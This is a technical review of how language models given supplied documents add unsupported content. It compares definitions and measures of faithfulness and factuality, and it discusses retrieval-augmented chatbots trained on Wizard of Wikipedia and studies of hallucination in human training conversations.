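# Supplied knowledge and unsupported content in fine-tuned and prompted language models

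## What counts as unsupported content, and how it is measured

A large language model answers a question partly from its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can state from its weights alone, and partly from any text supplied with the question. Parametric knowledge goes out of date and doesn't cover private material such as a company's internal files. Developers therefore supply documents, such as product manuals for a support chatbot, statutes for a legal assistant, or an encyclopaedia article for a chatbot that talks about films. The practical question is whether a model given the right document stops adding things that the document does not contain, and whether further training for the task helps. Published error rates differ enormously, in good part because researchers counted different things.

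### Supplying documents, prompting and fine-tuning

The usual way to supply documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which works in four steps.

1. A developer splits a collection of documents into passages and builds an index of them. The index may list the words in each passage, or it may store an embedding, a vector of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together.
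2. When a user asks something, a search program ranks the passages against the question and picks the top few.
3. The software pastes those passages into the model's input beside the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them.
4. The model generates its reply word by word.

Nothing in the last step confines the model to the passages. They influence each next word, and so do the weights.

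Supplied knowledge can be either retrieved or gold. Retrieved knowledge is text that a search program has chosen, and it may not contain the answer. Gold knowledge is the one document known to contain what the reply needs. In many experiments, researchers give the model gold knowledge instead of running a search. This isolates the model's errors, because a bad search can no longer cause a bad reply.

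A prompted model keeps its weights unchanged and receives instructions, sometimes with a few worked examples, in its input. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the model's training on examples of the task. Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation, so many experimenters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA replaces a $d \times k$ weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where the trainable matrices $B$ and $A$ are $d \times r$ and $r \times k$, and $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, LoRA trains 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million it freezes.

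The categories "prompted" and "fine-tuned" overlap, because developers fine-tune every chat model to follow instructions and hold a conversation before they release it. An experiment that contrasts the two is therefore comparing a model that had further training for a particular task with one that did not.

### Faithful replies and true replies

Suppose a visitor asks a chatbot about a museum, and the supplied knowledge is one line from an old leaflet: "The Harbour Museum is open Tuesday to Sunday, 10:00 to 17:00." The museum now closes at 15:00 on Sundays. Entry is free on the first Thursday of the month, and there is no café.

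| Reply | Does the leaflet support it? | Is it true today? |
|---|---|---|
| It opens at 10:00 on Tuesdays. | Yes | Yes |
| It stays open until 17:00 on Sundays. | Yes | No |
| Entry is free on the first Thursday of the month. | No | Yes |
| There is a café on the top floor. | No | No |

Faithfulness concerns the middle column, since a faithful reply contains only what the supplied knowledge supports. Factuality concerns the right-hand column. The free Thursday and the café are both unsupported content, although only the café would mislead anyone. The Sunday closing time is faithful but wrong, and a visitor who relied on it would arrive after closing. If the model's training data included the new Sunday hours, there is also a knowledge conflict, meaning that the supplied text contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, and the more faithful reply is false.

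*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two criteria formally. Let $R$ be the reference text and $c$ a claim in the answer. An answer fails on faithfulness if $R$ gives insufficient evidence for any of its claims ($R \not\models c$). It fails on factual correctness only if $R$ contradicts one of its claims ($R \models \neg c$), or if a specific claim such as a name, a date or a number is false. Missing support is a weaker condition than contradiction. For example, the leaflet neither supports nor contradicts the claim about the free Thursday.

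"Hallucination" can refer to either failure or to a mixture of the two. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 replies that people checked against the supplied text, counts remarks like the free-Thursday one as hallucination. One example is a reply that names a local officer whom the source never names. Niu, Wu and colleagues included such details because models often get them wrong, partly as parametric knowledge goes out of date, and because RAG applications usually forbid them anyway. They gave details that might be true a separate tag so that other researchers could exclude them.

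Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) defined hallucination differently in *AgenticFinBench*. They gave 230 real financial requests to 18 agents (models that can search and calculate) and had another model check every claim, first against the record of what the agent had retrieved and computed, then against outside evidence. A claim counted as a hallucination only if it failed both checks, as the museum's café would. One hallucination was an agent's report that a toymaker's shares had risen 16.6% in the year, when the prices and research it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%. Another agent correctly explained that the cost of capital includes the return that shareholders demand, and this did not count as a hallucination even though nothing it had retrieved mentioned the point. A wrong inflation figure that an agent had copied from somebody's reading notes on an investment book did not count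 either, because the error came from the source. The audit also needed a category that the museum example lacks, for unsupported claims that the auditing model could neither confirm nor refute.

Counting every unsupported claim as a hallucination greatly changes the totals. Zhou and colleagues calculated the effect of doing so and found that between 43% and 91% of the claims flagged this way were true, depending on the agent.

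*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) examined one-sentence news summaries and found that over 90% of the additions that could not come from the article were wrong. An unsupported statement from a 2020 model was therefore probably false. This no longer holds for the best agents of 2026. Among the unsupported claims of GPT-6 Astra that the financial auditors could settle, 0.2% were false, although the share was 29.5% for one DeepSeek agent. The comparison is rough because news summaries and financial research are different tasks, but a faithfulness score is much weaker evidence of truthfulness for a recent model than it was for a 2020 model. The score still measures whether a reader can check the reply against the document, which is what matters when the document is a contract or a patient's notes.

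Unsupported content also comes in two forms: a reply can contradict the document or add something the document doesn't contain. In one contradiction from *RAGTruth*, the passage gives 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, but the model's reply gave 20 to 32 weeks. Niu and colleagues found additions to be much more common than contradictions, especially in question answering. When judging conversational replies, some researchers count even opinions as hallucination if the document doesn't contain them.

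A model can avoid unsupported content by refusing to answer. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) notes that a model which refuses every question scores 100% on faithfulness. It reports a similar case in which ChatGPT-5-mini, prompted not to make things up, scored high on faithfulness in exactly the conditions where it failed to extract the facts. Abstention, declining to answer because the supplied knowledge lacks the answer, is correct only when the answer really is missing. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) include this condition in their definition of faithfulness in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. They ask each question twice, once with a sufficient text and once with the key information altered to make the text insufficient, and report how often the model answers when it should abstain and how often it abstains when it should answer. Most of their 39 models lean towards answering.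 Llama-3.3-70B answered 33% of the questions it should have declined and declined 8% of those it should have answered. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 12% and 48%, so a test that counted only unsupported answers would have made it look much better than Llama-3.3-70B.

### Who or what does the checking

Researchers judge automatic methods against human judgments. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) asked annotators whether an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. Annotators first decide whether they can understand the statement, and only then whether the source supports it. The first step is necessary because statements in a conversation can depend on what came before. "He was 25 years old" is unclear on its own, but after a question about George Harrison's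 first solo album it means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his birth date and the release date supports that statement, though the reader has to do the subtraction. The test deliberately does not assess whether the source is correct.

Annotators disagree more about which words in a reply are unsupported than about whether the reply contains any unsupported content. For *RAGTruth*, two people independently read each reply and marked the exact words that lacked support. They agreed on 91.8% of replies but on only 78.8% of the marked passages.

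Human checking is slow and expensive, so most studies automate it. One tool is an entailment classifier, a model trained to estimate the probability that one text implies another. *TRUE* (2022) compared automatic methods on datasets from several tasks and found that two kinds did well across them, large entailment classifiers and methods that generate questions from a reply and compare the reply's answers with the source's.

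Such a classifier measures faithfulness, though, and its output is a poor measure of truth. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to quiz-style questions as factually correct or not. They then used an entailment classifier with 11 billion weights to test whether the dataset's short reference answers implied those same answers. Its agreement with the human labels was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.03 to 0.05 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). In over 98% of the disagreements, the classifier flagged an answer that the person had labeled correct. A reference answer may be just a name, which doesn't imply the other details in a full-sentence answer, even when those details are correct.

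Word overlap is the method that needs the least computation. The program counts the words that a reply shares with the source and often reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (here the share of the reply's words that occur in the source) and recall (the share of the source's words that occur in the reply). A reply can contradict the source and still score well. In the museum example, "open on Sundays" and "closed on Sundays" differ by only one word. A reply that copies the whole leaflet gets the highest score, whether or not it answers the question. In the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, a related measure, ROUGE-L, reached a kappa of 0.35 to 0.47, and most of its errors were false answers that it failed to flag. They measured overlap with reference answers, so this is only indirect evidence about overlap with a source document.

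A judge model is a language model that receives a reply, the text to check it against, and an instruction to decide whether the reply passes. Judges reject some good replies and pass some bad ones, and their verdicts depend on how the instruction is worded. When Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a faithfulness-style instruction, it flagged 144 of 300 answers that the human annotator had accepted as correct, and it missed none of the bad ones. With an instruction that asked about factual correctness, it raised only 40 false alarms on the same answers but missed 17 bad ones. Claude Opus 4.7 changed its verdicts far less. A finding such as "a judge model found hallucination in half the replies" is therefore hard to interpret without the instruction the judge was given.

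Researchers can also train a model to detect unsupported content. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its detector, with 8 billion weights, judged faithfulness better than GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 tasks. In a smaller experiment, *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) trained a classifier on HaluEval, a dataset that pairs faithful replies with hallucinated ones that ChatGPT wrote on request. The classifier was tested on held-out replies and scored by F1, which combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of hallucinated replies it caught. It scored 0.97 for question answering and 0.82 for dialogue. Chundru and Biswas suggest that dialogue scored lower because conversational replies are shorter and more implicit, with fewer words that tie them to the source.

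That may be so, but another of their tests suggests that the high figure is the anomaly. When they ran the same detector without the source text, its F1 on question answering fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. A detector that does equally well without the source is not checking the reply against it, and has probably learned what ChatGPT's invented answers look like. The score fell only slightly more on dialogue, from 0.82 to 0.79, but on summaries it fell from 0.96 to 0.73. The exact values also deserve some caution. HaluEval's test set is split evenly between good and bad replies, so with the accuracy of 0.94 reported for summaries, F1 could be at most 0.943, not the reported 0.96.

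Chundru and Biswas then used the same detector to grade a small Qwen model that they had fine-tuned to prefer HaluEval's faithful answers to its hallucinated ones. The share of replies that the detector flagged fell from 85.5% to 37.7% after fine-tuning. They acknowledge that the detector and the model were trained on the same data. The detector had also flagged nearly all biomedical claims, which look nothing like HaluEval, as hallucinated. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore mean only that the model's replies had become more like the detector's training data.

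### Counting claims or counting replies

Two studies that use the same definition and method can still report rates that differ by a factor of ten or more, if one reports the share of claims that are unsupported and the other reports the share of replies that contain an unsupported claim. Suppose that 2% of a model's claims are unsupported and that the errors are independent. A reply of $n$ claims then has no unsupported claims with probability $0.98^n$. For 20 claims, $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$, so about a third of replies contain at least one unsupported claim. The share is 10% for replies with five claims and 64% for replies with fifty.

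Real systems come fairly close to this. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, split legal answers into claims and counted each one that the evidence contradicted or left unsupported. GPT-5, with a search program that matches words, made 17.9 claims per answer on the EU's data protection law. Of its claims 1.5% counted as hallucinated, and of its answers 20.1% contained one. Independence would predict 24%. (Their separate rates for contradicted claims alone are harder to use. On a French-language civil code several of them exceed the rates that include unsupported claims as well, which is impossible if the one group is part of the other.)

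The reply-level rate is lower when errors cluster in a few replies. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 12 of 40 replies from three commercial tools, and the affected replies from Gemini contained four each on average, although 40 replies is a very small sample. Among the financial agents, DuMate and a DeepSeek agent each had a hallucinated claim in 41.7% of their replies, but DuMate's rate per claim was nearly four times as high, at 2.38% against 0.62%. Clustering probably explains part of this gap, but the DeepSeek agent also wrote far more, about 127 claims per reply to DuMate's 39.

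How models rank can depend on the unit counted. In the *RAGTruth* data, Llama-2-13B had fewer replies with unsupported passages than the smaller Llama-2-7B (1,677 against 1,832) but more such passages in total (3,799 against 3,302). The unit can also vary within one benchmark. *HalluHard* (2026) scores whole replies in its coding tasks and a sample of up to five claims per reply in its other tasks, so the coding rates are not directly comparable with the others.

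Reply length is a particular problem when researchers compare fine-tuned models with prompted ones, because fine-tuning on short replies teaches a model to write short replies. Suppose a fine-tuned model makes three claims per reply and a prompted model makes twenty, and 2% of each model's claims are unsupported. If we again assume that errors are independent, 6% of the fine-tuned model's replies would contain unsupported content, compared with 33% of the prompted model's, even though both models keep equally closely to the document.

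## Chatbots fine-tuned to search Wikipedia

In *Are Pre-trained Language Models Knowledgeable to Ground Open Domain Dialogues?*, Zhao, Wu and Xu (2020) argued that a chatbot may not need supplied documents in addition to its parametric knowledge. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on conversations about factual topics but left out the documents that the human speakers had been reading. Four annotators then judged its replies to 500 conversations on topics outside the training set. They found correct knowledge in 41.4% of the replies, compared with 42.0% for DRD, a model that did receive documents. But GPT-2 offered facts in more of its replies than DRD did (74.6% against 64.2%), so it was right less often when it offered them (about 55% of the time, against 65% for DRD). Its mistakes were typically in numbers, dates and places. In one reply, it wrote that Elvis Presley moved to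 Nashville in 1926 at the age of 14, but he was born in 1935.

Shuster, Poff and colleagues at Facebook AI Research (2021) directly compared chatbots with and without search in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. Their study is the first strong evidence that retrieval helps in conversation. They fine-tuned BART, a model with 400 million weights, on one set of conversations, once without documents and once with a program that searches Wikipedia. Because both versions were fine-tuned on the same conversations, the difference between them can be attributed to retrieval, but the experiment doesn't show whether prompting would have worked as well. GPT-3 was not part of the experiments, but an opening illustration shows it, without documents, describing the AI researcher Kyunghyun Cho as a former Go champion.

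### The Wizard of Wikipedia conversations

The main dataset was *Wizard of Wikipedia*, which Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) built from chats between pairs of crowdworkers. One plays a curious apprentice and the other a knowledgeable wizard, and they discuss a topic such as Gouda cheese or Arnold Schwarzenegger. Before each of the wizard's replies, a search program shows the wizard (but not the apprentice) about 61 sentences from Wikipedia. The wizard clicks the one sentence that the reply will draw on, then writes the reply. Wizards chose the option to use no sentence 6.2% of the time. The clicked sentence serves as the gold knowledge for that turn.

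In one conversation, the apprentice works as a lifeguard, and the wizard's screen shows a sentence about lifeguards who also carry out mountain rescues. The wizard says they have heard of this and asks whether it is part of the apprentice's job too. Dinan and colleagues had told wizards to work the text into an engaging reply rather than simply repeat it. Wizards also added their own feelings and experiences, and a model fine-tuned on the dialogues learns from those remarks too.

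The dataset has 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics. Of the test conversations, 965 are on topics that also occur in the training set, and 968 are on 58 "unseen" topics that do not. These topics are absent only from the fine-tuning data. BART's original training text included Wikipedia, so its weights could already hold facts about them.

### RAG-Token and Fusion-in-Decoder

Shuster and colleagues mostly used a neural search program called Dense Passage Retriever (DPR). It represents the conversation so far and each of 21 million 100-word Wikipedia passages as vectors, and scores a passage by the dot product of its vector with the conversation's. These scores are converted into a probability $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ for each passage $z$ given the conversation $x$. The designs differ in how the generator, the model that writes the reply, uses the top few passages.

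RAG-Token comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave the technique its name. The generator processes the conversation with each passage separately, and each time produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). RAG-Token averages these predictions, giving more weight to passages that scored higher in the search. It then adds a token to the reply and repeats the calculation for the next one. The probability of a reply $y$ with $N$ tokens is

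$$p(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{N} \; \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1}),$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token, and $\eta$ and $\theta$ stand for the weights of the retriever and the generator. Since the search probabilities are part of the formula, training the system to produce good replies also trains its search. (Only the encoding of the conversation changes. The passage vectors stay fixed, because recomputing 21 million of them would be expensive.)

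The sum sits inside the product, so neighboring tokens can come from different passages. This allows a reply to combine facts, and it also allows the reply to mix them up. Suppose the search returns passages about two footballers, one from Paris with the birth year 1977 and one from Lyon with the birth year 1980, and gives each a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that the generator simply copies whichever passage it has. RAG-Token gives each city a probability of 0.5 and then, whichever city it has written, gives each year a probability of 0.5. Half of the total probability goes to replies that pair one man's city with the other man's year. A real generator takes account of the city already written, which makes such mixtures rarer, but nothing in the formula rules them out. Lewis and colleagues also defined a variant called RAG-Sequence, which moves the sum outside the product:

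$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1}).$$

Here each passage has to account for the whole reply, and in the footballer example the mixed replies get a probability of zero.

Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) combines the passages at a different point. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, joined each passage to the question and had an encoder turn each of these texts into vectors separately. A decoder then writes the answer while attending to the vectors of all the passages at once. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) gives a compact formula for this,

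$$a = D\big([E(\tilde p_1); \ldots; E(\tilde p_n)]\big),$$

where $\tilde p_i$ is passage $i$ joined to the question, $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. The order of the passages makes no difference to the answer. Separate encoding also keeps the cost down: the encoder's work grows in proportion to the number of passages, whereas for one long combined text it would grow with the square.

FiD's formula doesn't include search probabilities, so training FiD doesn't improve the search. This is a handicap in conversation, because DPR had been trained on search queries and trivia questions. On familiar topics, it put the wizard's gold sentence among its top five passages only 13.8% of the time. Training DPR as part of RAG raised that to 36.8%. Shuster and colleagues therefore trained a retriever with RAG first and then used it with FiD, a combination they call FiD-RAG.

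### Error rates with and without search

Human annotators judged 100 replies from each system on the unseen topics. They could see the conversation, the human wizard's reply, the gold sentence and, for systems with search, the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the reply. A reply counted as hallucination if some of it was factually incorrect or an "admixture of ideas". Annotators could also mark a reply as unclear.

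| System | Passages | Contains a factual error | Contains some correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART without search | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

Search cut the share of replies with an error by between two thirds and nearly nine tenths, a drop far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. Over 80% of replies from the systems with search contained correct knowledge, compared with about a third of BART's, so these systems did not reduce errors by avoiding facts. Differences among the systems with search are less certain. The 9.1-point gap between RAG-Token and FiD-RAG with five passages is only about two standard errors.

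BART without search had the highest engagingness score in the table. Shuster and colleagues nevertheless concluded that models can be made more factual without becoming worse at conversation. Their results support this only loosely. RAG-Token and FiD-RAG with five passages scored about eight points below BART, which could be chance, but RAG-Sequence's 14-point shortfall is harder to explain that way. RAG-Sequence seems to be good at using knowledge and poor at conversation. Another variant, which runs separate searches for separate turns of the conversation, scored 85.0% on engagingness, almost the same as BART, but 21.0% of its replies contained an error.

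### Correct replies and supported replies

These percentages measure factuality, not faithfulness. A published example shows the difference. The apprentice named Thierry Henry as a favorite player and asked for the wizard's opinion. BART without search replied that Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams, and both statements are false. RAG-Token replied "I love him too!" and correctly described him as a French football coach and former player born in 1977. FiD-RAG's reply also expressed love for Henry, gave the right birth year, and described him as the current manager of Monaco.

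Henry was Monaco's manager when Facebook's copy of Wikipedia was made, but he had left by the time the study came out. Shuster and colleagues noted this and did not highlight the statement as false. They judged this reply by its source, although the annotators were asked about factual correctness. No encyclopaedia supports the declaration of love, but it could not count as an error either, because it is not a factual claim. If invented opinions counted as hallucination, both replies that used search would contain hallucinations.

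A true statement that the model supplied from its weights would also have passed, even if no passage contained it. RAG models do make such statements. Lewis and colleagues found that their model correctly answered 11.8% of the questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches, for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. In another test, it wrote quiz clues about Ernest Hemingway. The passages influenced the first token of each book title, but the model could then complete the title from its weights. The 7.9% for FiD-RAG therefore does not measure how often its replies contained unsupported content, and the true rate could be much higher.

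The annotators were researchers from the lab that ran the study. They may have checked facts more carefully than crowdworkers would, but they may also have had an interest in the result, and they would have known from the retrieved passage beside a reply that it came from a system with search. The percentages are not whole numbers, so the totals behind them were not all exactly 100, perhaps because unclear replies were left out. These limitations could not plausibly explain a gap of 50 points, but they matter more for the rankings among the systems with search, which depend on a handful of judgments.

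### Knowledge F1

Human evaluation was practical for only a few systems, so Shuster and colleagues introduced an automatic measure, Knowledge F1. It is the word-overlap F1 between a reply and the gold sentence. If the reply has $m$ words, the gold sentence has $n$, and they share $s$, the score is $2s/(m+n)$.

*Reason first, then respond* (Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues, 2021) includes a conversation about huskies that shows how the measure works. The gold sentence has 19 words and is about sled dogs hauling supplies in the Arctic. The human wizard wrote "Sled dogs, including Huskies, are used for transportation in arctic areas", which has 11 words and shares 7 with the gold sentence, for a score of $14/30$, or 47%. BART wrote "Yes, they are used for sled dog racing", which shares only "for" and "sled" with the gold sentence and scores $4/27$, or 15%. BART's reply is true and fits the conversation,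 but it scores low because it is about a different fact from the one the wizard chose.

On conversations about familiar topics, BART's Knowledge F1 was 17.7% without documents, 26.0% with passages retrieved by RAG-Token, and 61.2% with the gold sentence. Retrieval missed most of the possible gain, mainly because the search usually failed to find the gold sentence. No particular score is clearly ideal, though. The human wizards' replies scored only 35.9%, so the model that received the gold sentence followed its wording much more closely than people did. On a second dataset, of conversations about films, the three scores were 6.6%, 8.2% and 8.6%, and the human replies scored 5.2%.

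Still, the measure followed the human verdicts well. Across the nine systems in the human evaluation, its correlation with the hallucination rate was −0.95, while ordinary F1, which compares the reply with the human wizard's reply, reached only −0.55. Part of the −0.95 correlation must come from BART without search, which is far from the other eight systems on both the measure and the hallucination rate. The human evaluation also left out the model with gold knowledge, so that model's high score of 61.2 shows that it used the sentence, but not how many false statements it added.

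Shuster and colleagues tried RAG-Token with three sizes of BlenderBot, a model trained on online discussions, as the generator. Knowledge F1 fell from 23.9 with 90 million weights to 20.2 with about 3 billion. They suspected that the largest model was relying on its conversational fluency instead of the passages.

### Why more passages led to more errors

Increasing the number of passages from 5 to 25 raised FiD-RAG's error rate from 7.9% to 19.8%. RAG-Token's error rate rose from 17.0% to 21.5%, which could be chance, but Knowledge F1 also worsened for both models with more passages. RAG-Token's score fell from 27.6 with one passage to 23.9 with 50. FiD-RAG's score fell from 28.5 with one passage to 21.2 with 25 and 15.9 with 100, which is lower than BART's score without any documents.

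One likely reason is that the additional passages were mostly irrelevant. After training with RAG, the search returned the gold sentence in its first passage 28.1% of the time and in its first five 36.8% of the time, so the four additional passages supplied it less than 10% of the time. When Shuster and colleagues limited the search to the opening paragraphs of the roughly 3,000 articles that the dataset covers, RAG-Token's Knowledge F1 rose from 26.0 to 28.3.

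They also blamed the mixing of facts from different passages. RAG-Sequence supports this explanation, because it does not mix passages and its Knowledge F1 stayed between 27.4 and 27.9 however many it received. But mixing can't be the only cause, because FiD-RAG also combines its passages, and with five of them it had the lowest error rate in the study. In the human evaluation, FiD-RAG's replies contained correct knowledge less often with 25 passages than with five (81.4% against 96.1%) and were slightly more engaging. Both changes made them more like the replies of BART without search, which suggests that the decoder may also have been relying less on the passages and more on its weights.

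Izacard and Grave had found the opposite in question answering. Their FiD model's accuracy kept improving up to 100 passages, rising 3.5 points on Natural Questions between 10 and 100. This could be because a factual question usually has one short answer, and every additional passage is another chance to find it. A conversation allows many acceptable replies, so additional passages mainly add other facts for the reply to drift towards.

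Shuster and colleagues varied the number of passages only when testing, so some of the harm they observed may also have come from giving the models more passages than they had learned to handle. Izacard and Grave normally trained and tested with the same number of passages. When they trained with 5 and tested with 100, accuracy on Natural Questions dropped from 46.5% to 37.8%. A further 1,000 training steps with 100 passages brought it back to 45.0%.

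### Later chatbots with search

A few months later, Adolphs and colleagues, from the same research group, repeated the human evaluation with the same definitions on 100 turns about unseen topics. Annotators found errors in 64% of replies from BART and 16% from a RAG model, close to the original figures. The new system, K2R, first writes out the fact it will use and then writes a reply from that fact. Annotators found errors in 7% of its replies. This time search did not make replies less engaging. RAG scored 66% for engagement, BART 52% and K2R 53%.

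The gap was far smaller when crowdworkers judged the replies. In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) gave BART a live web search and had crowdworkers mark its replies as they chatted with it. The crowdworkers marked 5.3% of replies as factually incorrect, against 7.1% for BART without search. With about 760 replies per system, that is roughly 40 errors against 54, a difference that could be due to chance. They also marked more of the replies as engaging when BART had search (81.4% against 69.9%).

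BART without search is unlikely to have made only a tenth as many errors here as in the earlier study. The lab's annotators judged finished replies with a gold sentence in front of them, while the crowdworkers had to keep up a conversation and could easily miss a plausible wrong date. The crowdworkers also judged fewer than half of the replies to be knowledgeable, so many replies may have contained little that could be wrong. Komeili and colleagues found the same kinds of failure as before. For example, their chatbot said Bruno Mars had worked on Cardi B's "Bodak Yellow", but he had collaborated with her only on other songs.

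*Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (Shuster, Komeili and colleagues, 2022) used a similar crowdworker evaluation. BlenderBot 1, which has no search, made factual errors in 9.1% of its turns, while its successor with search, BlenderBot 2, made them in 4.2%. But BlenderBot 2 was also knowledgeable in fewer turns (27.9%, compared with 36.2%), so it may have made fewer errors partly because it stated fewer facts. The paper's new system, SeeKeR, writes a search query, copies out the relevant sentences from the results, and only then writes its reply. It avoided this problem, as it was knowledgeable in 46.5% of turns and made errors in 3.9%.

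*LaMDA* (2022), Google's work on conversational models, measured groundedness, the extent to which a reply's claims can be checked against a known source. This criterion is closer to faithfulness. The paper reports that making the model larger left groundedness far below human level, and that letting the model call a search system offered a way to improve groundedness significantly.

By 2023 researchers could build such a chatbot without fine-tuning. *WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023) prompted GPT-4 through seven steps, which included filtering the retrieved passages and checking each claim in a draft against Wikipedia. In simulated conversations, 97.3% of its claims were factually accurate, but this rate is not comparable with the earlier ones, which were per reply. Semnani and colleagues chose not to test it on *Wizard of Wikipedia* because the original training of GPT-3, GPT-4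 and LLaMA had covered all of its topics. A newer model could therefore give correct replies about the 58 "unseen" topics from its weights alone, and counting its factual errors would be a poor test of whether it was using the documents.

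## Training conversations in which people go beyond their source

The human wizards in *Wizard of Wikipedia* added their own feelings and experiences to the facts they looked up, and a chatbot trained on their conversations may learn to do the same. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked whether fine-tuned chatbots add unsupported content because of their training conversations or because of the models themselves. They compared human replies in three datasets with the text each speaker had been reading, then fine-tuned models on the same datasets and examined the models' replies. Every model received the gold snippet, so the search errors that limited the gains from retrieval on *Wizard of Wikipedia* could not affect the results.

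### What people added to their snippets

The other two datasets were CMU-DoG, in which people discuss films with a section of the film's Wikipedia article in front of them, and TopicalChat, which draws on Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles. A snippet has about 27 words in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, 215 in CMU-DoG and 300 in TopicalChat. Each reply received one of five labels, which these examples from *Wizard of Wikipedia* illustrate.

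| Label | Topic of the snippet | What the reply did |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | Dragons as legendary creatures in many cultures | Admitted not knowing where dragons came from, but said that they feature in myths around the world |
| Hallucinated | Stories in which a time traveler changes history | Named a Harry Potter story as the speaker's favorite version of time travel |
| Partly hallucinated | Love as a range of emotional and mental states | Agreed that people portray romance as impossible deeds, then paraphrased the snippet |
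| Generic | The origins of hard rock in the 1960s | Asked whether the other person was a fan of hard rock |
| Uncooperative | Marketing as a way to win and keep customers | Gave a definition of marketing to a job-seeker who had asked what the speaker did for a living |

A reply counts as hallucinated here if it doesn't follow from the snippet, even if it is true. Opinions, feelings and personal experiences count too.

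Two students with a background in linguistics labeled 200 randomly chosen replies from each dataset's training set. They had trained with the researchers and justified 50 of their ratings in writing. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 for Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.85 for CMU-DoG and 0.83 for TopicalChat.

The linguists found that 62.0% of the human replies in *Wizard of Wikipedia* went beyond the supplied text, 19.7% entirely and 42.3% in part. The total was similar for CMU-DoG (66.5%) and TopicalChat (63.9%), but far more of those replies went entirely beyond the text (61.4% and 46.8%). Four crowdworkers then labeled 4,000 replies from *Wizard of Wikipedia* and judged that 74.4% went beyond the text entirely or in part. This 12-point gap is more than three times the standard error of the smaller sample, so the crowdworkers were probably readier than the linguists to label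 a reply as going beyond the text.

These figures do not measure how often speakers said something false. Opinions and personal remarks made up 50.9% of the hallucination in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. The rest included facts from the speakers' own knowledge, which Dziri and colleagues did not check for accuracy. One wizard, whose snippet was about science fiction and the consequences of innovation, recommended the television series *Fringe* as well written. This was reasonable in a chat, and the wizards' instructions had asked for engaging replies. Such remarks become a problem when the conversations are used to train a model that is supposed to keep to its source.

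### Models fine-tuned on these conversations

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned three models on each dataset. GPT-2 reads the snippet and the conversation as one text. DoHA, which builds on BART, attends to them separately. CTRL, a method from *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021), adds control codes to GPT-2's input. During training, the codes indicate whether the reply avoids the first person, how many words it shares with the snippet, and whether the snippet entails it. At inference, the developer sets the codes to request a reply that avoids the first person, shares many words with the snippet, and is entailed by it.

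The same two linguists labeled 200 replies from each model on each dataset. The table gives the percentage that were wholly or partly hallucinated.

| Replies written by | *Wizard of Wikipedia* | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2 went beyond the snippet more often than the people whose replies it was trained on, by more than three standard errors on every dataset. For DoHA, only the increase on TopicalChat is clearly larger than chance. These comparisons aren't exact, because the human replies came from the training sets and the models' replies from the test sets. On *Wizard of Wikipedia*, GPT-2's overall hallucination rate was 19.2 points higher than the human rate. Dziri and colleagues describe this as a rise in full hallucination, but their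 table shows that full hallucination rose by 46.3 points, from 19.7% to 66.0%, while partial hallucination fell from 42.3% to 15.2%. People tended to combine the snippet with something of their own, whereas GPT-2 often left the snippet out altogether. Given a definition of cinematography and asked for its thoughts, GPT-2 produced a reply whose speaker was studying the subject and had 15 years' experience of photography.

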